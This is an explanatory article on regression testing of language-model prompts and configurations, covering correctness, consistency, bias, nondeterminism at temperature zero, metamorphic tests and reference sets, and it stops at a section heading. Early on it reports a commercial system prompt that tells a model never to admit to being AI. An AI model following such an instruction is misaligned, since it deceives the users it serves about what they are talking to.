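# Testing prompts and custom model configurations for correctness, consistency and bias

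## What is being tested, and what counts as a regression?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A few companies, the providers, train large models and sell access to them over the internet. Many more organisations, the deployers, use that access to build products such as support assistants, document summarisers and coding tools. A deployer writes instructions, chooses a model version and some settings, connects documents and software tools, and occasionally trains the model further on its own examples. Together, these make up the configuration. Regression testing checks, after any change to the configuration or the service behind it, that behaviour which was acceptable before is still acceptable.

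A prompt is the text that a model receives. The user types part of it at the moment of use, and the deployer writes another part beforehand. The deployer's part, called the system prompt, comes before every user message and is usually hidden from the user. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. One prompt contained the line "NEVER lie or make things up", and another told the model never to admit to being AI. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide compares the deployer's instructions to a function in a programming language and the user's messages to the function's inputs, which vary while the instructions stay the same.

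### An invented example

In an invented example, a retailer uses a language model to sort customer complaints. The system prompt tells the model to give each complaint one of three labels (refund, repair, or escalate to a member of staff) and to draft a short reply. For testing, the retailer keeps a reference set of 200 complaints, 20 of them in Spanish, each with the label that experienced staff consider right. An employee then adds two lines to the system prompt. One lists English key phrases for each label, such as "money back" for a refund, and the other asks for shorter replies. The model labelled 172 complaints correctly before the edit and 176 after it.

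The rise in the score from 86% to 88% does not rule out regressions, though many teams would release the edit on that evidence. With a net gain of four correct labels, anywhere from none to 24 of the earlier successes could have been lost. The total also does not show whether the Spanish complaints were labelled as accurately as the English ones, and it covers only the labels, although one of the new lines concerns the replies. Because the employee made both changes at once, the rerun cannot separate their effects.

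### What can change

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, a method for deciding which tests to rerun first, locate possible changes at every level of such a system: the underlying model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the ordinary program code around the model, and external tools and filters. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, draws a similar boundary around the prompt as an engineered object. It takes in templates, worked examples, the logic that fetches documents, the sampling settings and the identity of the model, and a change to any of them counts as a change to the whole. For the complaint sorter, the parts and some invented changes to them look like this:

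| Part | What it is | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt, with any templates and worked examples | An employee adds two lines |
| Model version | The particular trained model that produces the answers | The retailer moves to a newer model |
| Sampling settings | Numbers that govern the choice among likely next fragments | The retailer lowers the randomness |
| Tools | Programs that the model can call, such as an order lookup | The lookup starts returning dates in another format |
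| Retrieved documents | Texts that a search step finds and adds to the prompt | A new returns policy replaces the old one |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model's internal numbers after further training on the deployer's examples | The retailer trains on last year's complaints |
| The provider's servers | The machines and software that run the model | The provider alters how it processes requests |

The retailer cannot control the servers and only partly controls the model version and the sampling settings. The best-known setting is temperature, which makes the choice of the next fragment more or less random. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not let users set it for GPT-5. OpenAI advises deployers to pin their products to a dated snapshot of the model, since even snapshots from the same model family can give different results. Pinning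 fixes only the model version, so everything else in the table can still change.

A single upgrade can also change more than one thing. OpenAI's developer changelog records that GPT-6.2 altered how one of the company's interfaces handles the field for top-level instructions, a place where deployers put their system prompts. A deployer that uses this field and upgrades to GPT-6.2 therefore changes both the model and how the field is handled, even if the prompt stays the same.

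### Two assumptions from ordinary software

In ordinary software, a regression occurs when a feature that used to work stops working after a change. The change may be a repair elsewhere in the program, a new feature, or an update to the operating system. Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning their old tests after each change. For example, a test of a tax calculator might enter a price of 100 and check that the program returns 120. A result of 119 would indicate a regression.

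Regression has an unrelated meaning in statistics, where it refers to estimating how one quantity varies with others, such as how a house's price varies with its floor area. Research on language models uses both senses, and readers can tell which is meant only from context.

The tax-calculator test relies on two assumptions: the same input always gives the same output, and a failed test means a fault. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AgentAssay* that neither holds for agents, language-model systems that work through a task in several steps using tools. Neither holds for the simpler complaint sorter either.

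If the retailer sends the same complaint twice, the two draft replies will probably differ in wording, partly because the program selects fragments at random and partly because of hardware effects that remain even at a temperature of zero. A test that compares the replies character by character would then report a failure even when both are fine. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes supplementing or replacing these exact comparisons with measures of how similar the meanings are, or with scores from another language model. Varying output also makes faults harder to track down, because an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure has to control, replay or at least log the random elements of the run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that current testing frameworks give little support for this.

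How much variation between runs matters depends on whether one measures the overall success rate or the results for individual items. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. Three runs of one model on one task are limited evidence about variation in general.

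Even in ordinary software, a failed test does not always mean a fault. Flaky tests pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, and Bhardwaj cites research attributing 2–16% of test failures in large projects to them. Programmers treat flakiness as a defect to remove, but in a language model this variation is a property of the model being tested. A model may also get a case wrong every time without anyone having broken anything. The international quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC (2023), allows for such errors: with machine-learning methods, "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs".

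*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on classifying online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts, and treated each pair of versions as an update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Each of these cases is an item regression. The models are long out of date, and the rate for current ones may be quite different. Even at a lower rate, a team that treated every item regression as a bug would block good updates along with bad ones.

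An overall average has the opposite weakness, because it can stay level while one group of users gets much worse service. Ma and colleagues and Muse and colleagues both recommend an approach in between, which is to test slices, or subsets of cases that share a feature. A test then fails when a slice's score falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. In the complaint sorter, the 20 Spanish complaints are an obvious but small slice. Each one moves the slice's score by five percentage points, so a test with a strict threshold would often fail by chance.

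Bhardwaj restates the definition in terms of probability. In ordinary software a regression has occurred if the new program's output differs from the old one's on the same input. For a system with varying output, Bhardwaj compares how often it passes:

p(new) < p(base) − δ

Here p(base) is the probability of an acceptable output before the change, p(new) is the probability after it, and δ is the smallest drop that the deployer cares about. Suppose the sorter labels a certain complaint correctly 95% of the time before an edit and 80% of the time after it. If δ is 10 percentage points, that is a regression, because 80% is below the 85% threshold. The retailer cannot observe these probabilities and has to estimate them from repeated runs. Two or three runs would be too few to decide, and for such cases Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The deployer chooses δ, and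 may accept a drop in the tone of replies that would be unacceptable in decisions to refuse refunds.

### Correctness, consistency and bias

A change to a prompt or model configuration can make outputs less correct, less consistent or more biased. Correctness is agreement with a reference answer, which may be a single right answer or a list of properties that the output must have. The ISO/IEC quality model defines it as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision that the task needs. Consistency means that the same input gets equivalent outputs on repeated runs. Bias is a systematic difference in outputs that follows a feature which should not affect them, such as a customer's name. According to an ISO/IEC technical report (2021), one source of bias is existing societal bias against groups, which systems can reflect when they learn patterns from data.

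A sorter can fail on correctness, consistency or bias while passing on the other two. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a repair for a broken kettle, and the sorter answers "refund" on every run, whoever the customer is. It is consistent and treats customers alike, but it is wrong. Suppose instead that the policy accepts either a refund or a repair for faulty headphones, and the same complaint gets "refund" in the morning and "repair" in the afternoon, with no pattern across customers. Both labels are correct and no group does worse, but the sorter is inconsistent. Finally, suppose it always offers a refund for the headphones when the complaint has an English name on it, and always a repair when an otherwise identical complaint has a Spanish one. Each answer is within policy and stable from run to run, but the sorter is biased.

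The headphone cases work only because the policy permits two answers. When a complaint has only one right label, an inconsistent sorter must be wrong on some runs, and a sorter that gives different labels to two complaints that differ only in the name must be wrong about at least one of them. These errors also count against correctness, but they may barely change a score over 200 mixed cases.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to mistake for quality, because steady answers look reliable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compares the answer a model gives when it always selects the most likely next fragment of text with 15 further answers drawn with some randomness. If the first answer is wrong and all the others mean the same thing, the paper labels it a self-consistent error. Repeating the question will not expose such an error, because the answers all agree.

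*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, the models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, even after controlling for their scores on a test of medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would go wrong. This is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it does not show that making a configuration more consistent would make it less accurate.

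### The test loop

The retailer first records a baseline by running the 200 complaints through the current configuration and storing the outputs together with every setting. After making a change, it reruns the same complaints and compares the results in total, by slice and case by case. It then decides whether to release the change, reject it or collect more runs. If something has got worse, it repairs the configuration, reruns the cases and repeats the comparison, because the repair is also a change.

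Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes a similar cycle of defining, testing, diagnosing and fixing. Defining comes first because most requirements start out too vague to test. The retailer's "short reply" might become a reply of at most 80 words that names the next step and promises nothing the policy does not allow. Commey suggests a reference set, which practitioners often call a "golden set", of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures as a good start. Both figures are practitioners' rules of thumb.

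*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for rerunning the tests whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. It counts new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse results on bias as regressions, but not differences in wording alone.

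Anthropic also distinguishes capability tests from regression tests, which a single score mixes together. Capability tests contain tasks that the system still struggles with, so a low pass rate is normal. Regression tests contain tasks that it already handles, so their pass rate should be close to 100%. On this view, the retailer's regression tests are the 172 complaints out of 200 that the old prompt got right, or at least those it gets right reliably. The other 28 are a target for improvement.

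Even a two-line edit to a prompt deserves testing. In one of Commey's experiments, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to answer from supplied documents and cite them properly. It passed 26 of 30 cases without added rules, but only 9 when the user's prompt ended with generic rules of the kind that prompt-writing guides recommend. Stricter instructions about output format, however, improved data extraction on both models that Commey tried. The drop from 26 to 9 was the largest in the study, and the 30 cases were expanded from a smaller handwritten set, so the result shows that a plausible addition can do serious damage, but not how often this happens.

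### An unsettled definition

Software engineers have not agreed on what counts as a regression in a prompt-based system. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for prompt engineering, written after a workshop held alongside a software-engineering conference. It lists regression testing of prompt-based workflows among the directions to pursue. According to the agenda, researchers still have to establish what constitutes a regression when outputs vary, and which variation is acceptable. The group exercise behind the agenda had six participants, and the organisers say that it does not represent the field. Still, the proposals of Ma, Muse and Bhardwaj support the agenda on this point, since they define a regression at different levels and leave the threshold to whoever runs the test.

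The agenda is more specific about what a team should write down: the goal of the task, the model and its version, the prompt and system instructions, the context, examples and constraints, the output format, the evaluation criteria and the known limitations. Dingler goes further and argues that a regression is undefined without a stored specification, not just hard to measure. For example, the second line of the retailer's edit asked for shorter replies, and the replies became shorter. Suppose that some of them now omit how long a repair will take. The omission is a regression if the retailer had listed that detail as required; otherwise, the staff can only argue about whether the edit worked.

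## Why does the same question get different answers?

Suppose the retailer does list the repair time as a required detail, and after the edit one draft reply leaves it out. The edit may be to blame. But the old prompt might also have produced an incomplete reply if staff had run the complaint a second time, or if the customer had written "the kettle has stopped working" instead of "my kettle is broken". *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), following earlier work by Ahn and Yin, distinguishes inconsistency under repetition, when the input stays exactly the same, from inconsistency under rewording, when the input changes but its meaning does not. A tester who confuses the two may rewrite a prompt to fix variation that comes from the provider's servers.

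### How temperature sets the odds

At each step the model computes a score for every fragment of text, or token, in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it as:

p(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / [exp(y₁ / T) + exp(y₂ / T) + … + exp(yₙ / T)]

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens, T is the temperature and exp is the exponential function. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability.

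Suppose the complaint sorter has only two possible tokens for its label, "refund" with a score of 2 and "repair" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "refund" is exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(1)], or 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Halving the temperature doubles both exponents and raises the probability to 88%.

| Temperature | Probability of "refund" | Probability of "repair" | Chance that two runs differ |
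|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output. But deployers cannot set the temperature for some models, like GPT-5. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting when called through Amazon's Bedrock service.

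### Why temperature zero is not exact

Computers store scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

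*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation for the resulting variation. Engineers often blamed GPUs, the chips that run most large models, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit, and generating text typically involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first.

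The article traces the variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users in one batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The retailer's complaint can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, although no text passes from one user's request to another's.

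Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single swap can change the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the operations that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

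The fix slows the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimised. Only whoever runs the model can install such a fix, so a retailer that buys access over the internet will keep getting varying answers unless its provider installs it.

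Atil and colleagues had already run Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations and found that the results did not vary, which suggested that the serving software was responsible. But batching may not be the only cause in a commercial service. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* also lists routing requests to different kinds of hardware.

### How much identical runs differ

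How much the answers vary depends heavily on what one counts. The table shows invented results for running the retailer's 200 complaints through one configuration ten times.

| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rate | Share of inputs whose output text is identical in every run | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Answer agreement | Share of inputs whose final answer is the same in every run, whatever the wording | 184 of 200, or 92% |
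| Spread of accuracy | Score of the best run minus score of the worst run | 177 − 170 correct labels, or 3.5 points |

The exact-match rate matters when another program has to read the output and might fail on an unexpected format. Answer agreement is more informative when the output is a label or a decision. Of the three measures, only the spread of accuracy requires knowing the right answer.

Early measurements found that ChatGPT's answers to the same question varied worryingly often. For *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT five times for a program to solve each of 829 coding problems and ran the five programs on the same tests. At the default temperature of 1, 48% to 76% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. At temperature zero, the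 figure was still 18% to 44%.

Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times at temperature zero on eight multiple-choice tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions after seeing worked examples, it never produced identical text in all ten runs, and it chose the same answer every time on only 50% of the questions. It answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44% in all ten. Agreement tended to be lower when outputs were longer.

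Larger models seem to answer more consistently. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. On a general-knowledge test at a temperature of 0.3, small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Three models with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters reached 96% to 99%. Small models were much less consistent at higher temperatures. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 53% at 0.3 to 11% at 1.0.

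As in the GPT-5 runs on software requirements, the total varied less between runs than the individual answers did. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet the model gave no consistent answer to about a fifth of the questions.

In two 2026 studies, repeated runs gave mostly similar results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on coding problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems either passed every time or failed every time, and the rest had mixed results. In tests of *MemCode* (2026), a long-term memory system for AI agents, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers. The variation was largest in a category with just 96 questions.

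A newer model is not always steadier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran several models three times under an identical configuration to test how well they support clinical claims with quotations. Across its three runs, GPT-5.4-mini got 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one score, and 96.5, 95.6 and 96.0 on the score for verbatim quotation. A deployer who saw the first score rise by eight points after an edit might credit the edit with an improvement it did not cause. A later section covers the statistics of how many runs it takes to rule this out.

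### Tests that need no reference answer

Real customers rarely send the same complaint twice in the same words, so repeated runs cover only part of what they experience. Metamorphic tests cover more. The tester alters an input, states in advance how the answer should respond, and checks whether it does. For the complaint sorter, such relations might be:

- A paraphrase of the complaint leaves the label unchanged.
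- Listing the three labels in another order in the system prompt leaves the label unchanged.
- Adding that two earlier repairs have failed may move the label from "repair" to "escalate", but never the other way.

None of these checks requires staff to decide beforehand which label is right, so the retailer can run them on thousands of old complaints that nobody has labeled. Swapping the customer's name works on the same principle and tests for bias.

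In language processing, this approach goes back to CheckList, a testing method published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) cites it for showing that edits made from templates expose failures that a single test set misses. One school problem in the paper's own tests gives the thickness of four books, directly or by comparison, and asks for the total. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, answered correctly when the problem was phrased more politely or addressed to an artist, but replied that it lacked the information to answer when the problem was broken into smaller questions.

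A metamorphic test depends on its stated relation being correct. If a paraphrase changes "8 days" to "72 hours", the meaning has changed and the model is right to answer differently. Thakur and colleagues used a second language model to discard such paraphrases, but did not have people check its decisions. If two answers violate a correct relation, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which.

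Noise between identical runs can break a relation too, so a sound test measures both. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 models the job of marking texts, using 880 items and pairs of instructions with the same meaning. One instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", for instance, and its partner whether it was "accurate". Each model received both versions twice. The researchers then subtracted the agreement between two identical requests from the agreement between two differently worded ones:

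effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement across repeats

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, it gave the same rating to 99.8% of items when the prompt was repeated but only 79.2% when the prompt was reworded. Averaged over the models whose ratings were stable enough when the prompt was repeated, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence and 6 on factual accuracy. Agreement fell less when models chose the better of two texts, and the drop no longer clearly exceeded the researchers' two-point threshold once the analysis accounted for similarities between models from the same company.

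Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement on repetition can mislead when a model's ratings already vary on repetition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its coherence rating on only 67.0% of items, and its agreement across wordings was 61.6%. The difference of about five points makes it look more robust than Claude Haiku, although DeepSeek's ratings were less stable in both comparisons. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the effect of wording when agreement on repetition is below 90%.

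### Wording, format and the dispute over scoring

Prompt format became a prominent concern after Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that choices such as spacing and separators could greatly change a model's accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues put the largest change at 76 points on some benchmarks.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. Another searches the answer for a fixed pattern and can miss a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A new prompt format may therefore change how the model expresses its answer and cause the scoring program to record a loss of accuracy.

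Hua and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as steady as the judge model's, so the remedy is to recognise equivalent answers, whether with a judge model or another method.

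*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the objection for multiple-choice tests. Under standard scoring, the English and Spanish scores of four large open models differed by 3.0 to 7.3 points on a set of science questions. The gaps narrowed when the scoring also included paraphrases of each answer option.

But stable averages can hide unstable answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, which removes the problem of rigid scoring. Only 73% of the questions received the same mark under all 12 templates, and only 52% did in a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers took this as evidence that templates have little effect. A deployer could equally conclude that the template affected about one question in four, though some of those changes may be noise because the researchers ran each question only once per template.

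Thakur and colleagues also used a judge model for scoring, and still found that rewording had large effects. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as originally worded, but it answered the original and every rewording correctly for only 38.2% of them.

That drop is less severe than it sounds, because a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 rewordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The researchers also ran each wording only once and relied on temperature zero to remove noise, but the Feynman experiment shows that this doesn't reliably work. Their comparison of different edits is more useful to a tester. Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, while adding extra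 white space did so for 11.7%.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether rewording a question changes the answers more than repeating it does. The researchers gave four models about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings and collected five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. For Qwen3-8B on questions about common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its correctness could vary little. At temperature zero, answers to the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with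 up to 16.4% for different wordings.

The scoring in this study could recognise equivalent answers, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic check of the rewordings' meaning in about 97% of sampled cases. Hua and colleagues' objection therefore explains much of the swing in average scores, but not all of the change on individual questions. The four models are no longer among the strongest, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

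Faghih and colleagues also show why the average over several wordings is not enough. For each question, let A be the share of equivalent wordings that get a correct answer. The chance that k randomly chosen wordings all succeed is Aᵏ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. Suppose one sorter labels 80% of complaints correctly in any wording and always fails on the rest, while another labels every complaint correctly in 80% of wordings. Both average 80%, but if five customers describe the same problem in their own words, the first sorter labels all five correctly 80% of the time and the second only 33% of the time. The second is better only if one correct label in five is enough, which it almost always achieves. Among 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages, about half swapped rank depending on whether every attempt had to succeed or just one.

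Mistyped words can lower a model's accuracy more than paraphrases do. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each group of edits. Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points on average, and paraphrases by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Extra characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks and blank lines, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points but GPT-5's by less than one. Each figure is for the worst edit in its group, measured in single runs, so it includes some noise. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy, because a language model wrote them and may have tidied up the language. A retailer that tests only with such paraphrases could miss the effect of how customers type.

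Some behaviour barely changes when a prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect first, compared 262 prompts with paraphrases and found no statistically reliable shift in four models. The comparison was of overall rates, so individual answers may still have changed. There is also no established way to write a stable prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for judge models and found that models agreed more when the instructions about output format were stricter, but the link was no longer statistically clear after controlling for other features of the prompts.

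### Consistent and wrong

Consistent errors, like the sorter's refunds for broken kettles, also occur in real models. Pinhanez and colleagues asked BioMistral-7B, a small model further trained on medical text, 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam, ten times each at a temperature of 0.3. It answered 75% of the questions consistently, but only 34% of those consistent answers were right, so it consistently gave the same wrong answer to about half of the questions.

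Consistency was a stronger sign of correctness in a better model. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was right on 70% of all questions and on 79% of those it answered consistently. A deployer could withhold inconsistent answers, but this would leave 40% of the questions unanswered, and about one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

Metamorphic tests can miss such errors too. For example, a sorter that labels every complaint "refund" passes any test that paraphrases the complaint or reorders the options. The retailer might catch this error by adding a fact that should change the label, such as a purchase date far outside the refund period. It needs reference answers to find out how often ordinary complaints get the wrong label.

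## What counts as a correct answer, and who marks it?

A reference set supplies those answers. To start one, the retailer can draw real customer complaints at random and ask experienced staff to label them. The score on a random sample estimates how well the sorter does in ordinary use, because each kind of complaint appears about as often as it does in practice. But the sample will contain few rare cases, and some of those are the most serious. If one complaint in 1,000 describes a battery that caught fire, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. The retailer has to add such cases deliberately and score them separately, so that they do not distort the estimate.

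Staff can also draw test cases from the rules in the prompt. If the system prompt allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, they can write complaints about purchases made 29, 30 and 31 days ago, one that gives no date, and one from a customer who asks for an exception. A language model can help write them, but the results depend heavily on the request. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) simulated content moderators who each followed fixed rules, and counted how often a generated comment led the tested model to break those rules. This happened with 3% of comments when the researchers asked for typical user comments, and with 64% when they supplied the current prompt and asked for hard cases.

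Every fault found later should also go into the set, preferably with a few variants, so that a fix that works only for the original wording fails. The added cases are ones that failed, so a score on 220 cases is not comparable with an earlier score on 200. To compare two configurations, the retailer has to run both on the larger set.

### Disputed, held-out and outdated cases

Two members of staff should label each complaint independently, because their disagreements are informative. If one of them made a mistake, the label needs correcting. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the policy needs clarifying. If the policy allows both labels, either should count as correct. Settling disagreements by majority vote would hide which of these reasons applied.

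Even careful people disagree about the quality of free text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites a survey of human ratings of generated text in which agreement on subjective tasks was typically 0.3 to 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People's standards also change as they see more outputs, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues have called criteria drift, so it is worth rechecking the first day's labels at the end of marking.

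The retailer also needs a held-out set of cases that whoever edits the prompt does not see before the final check. The editor sees which working cases fail and can tailor the wording to them, so the score on those cases may rise without any benefit to new customers. Variants of one complaint should all go in the same set, or the held-out set will contain near copies of working cases. The held-out set should include both difficult and easy cases. For each of two topics, Lee and Kahng held out 20 real comments: eight borderline, nine clearly acceptable and three clear violations. A held-out set becomes less useful over time, because any case whose failure leads to another edit becomes a working case.

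Reference answers go out of date. If the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a sorter that follows the new policy will fail every old case about a purchase made three weeks ago. If each case records the rule it depends on, staff can find and relabel those cases on the day the rule changes. Cases that always pass are not outdated, and deleting them would be a mistake because a regression test consists largely of cases that already pass. Hiding cases whose results never change, as a participant in Lee and Kahng's experiment wanted to do, would make a long list easier to read without deleting any.

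### How developers test prompts

The developers whom researchers have studied rarely work this systematically. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots and call summarisers. Their test sets were often lists in a shared document, and after most edits they looked at a handful of outputs and judged them by feel. One team of three settled on a system prompt after sessions of an hour or two in which they tried about 100 queries. Another practitioner said full human review was feasible only about once a month.

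A larger study found the same reliance on manual work. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 developers, watched eight as they edited prompts, surveyed 50 and reviewed 72 tools. Most developers worked by hand even where tools existed, and one described comparing two prompt versions as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing". The study lists 50 questions that developers try to answer while changing a prompt. The tools offered no help with 16 of them, including how representative the test examples are. In the survey, 90% said this question came up often, and 90% said help with it would be very useful. When asked about checking whether a change had unexpectedly made behaviour worse, 87% wanted help. These figures probably overstate demand, because respondents rated a question only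 if they had already rated the broader task as frequent or worth supporting.

### An experiment with growing test sets

Lee and Kahng built a tool meant to make systematic testing quick enough for everyday edits. It proposes difficult inputs and shows how the model responds. The user marks each response as right or wrong and gives a reason for each wrong one. The tool then generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies more widely, suggests a change to the prompt and reruns every case collected so far. A judge model marks the new responses first, and the user can overrule it.

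Sixteen university students in South Korea each wrote two content-moderation prompts, with up to ten minutes for each. They wrote one with the tool and the other in a plain editor, where they had to think up test cases themselves. One prompt was for a campus forum and the other for restaurant reviews, and the researchers varied the order. Afterwards, each student labelled the 20 held-out comments according to the policy they had intended, and the researchers ran the finished prompt on the same comments.

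| Average per participant | With the tool | With the plain editor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test set | 14.19 | 7.94 | Yes |
| Saved versions of the prompt | 4.31 | 3.88 | No |
| Held-out decisions changed from the starting prompt, out of 20 | 4.25 | 3.25 | No |
| Match with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 | Yes |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The students' prompts matched their intentions better with the tool, but the experiment did not establish that these prompts changed more of the model's decisions. It may have been too small to detect a difference of one decision in 20. The distributions differed, since four students changed no decisions with the plain editor, while everyone changed at least one with the tool.

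The experiment cannot show that the larger test sets caused the better match, because the plain editor also lacked the suggested prompt changes. The students labelled the held-out comments after writing their prompts, so the tool may have helped them settle on a clearer policy. In the simulation with fixed rules, where the policy could not shift, one round of repair raised accuracy on held-out comments from 40% to 50%. Without the stated reasons and the similar cases, accuracy reached only 43%, which suggests that these two steps help repairs generalise, at least for simple rules.

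### Five ways of marking

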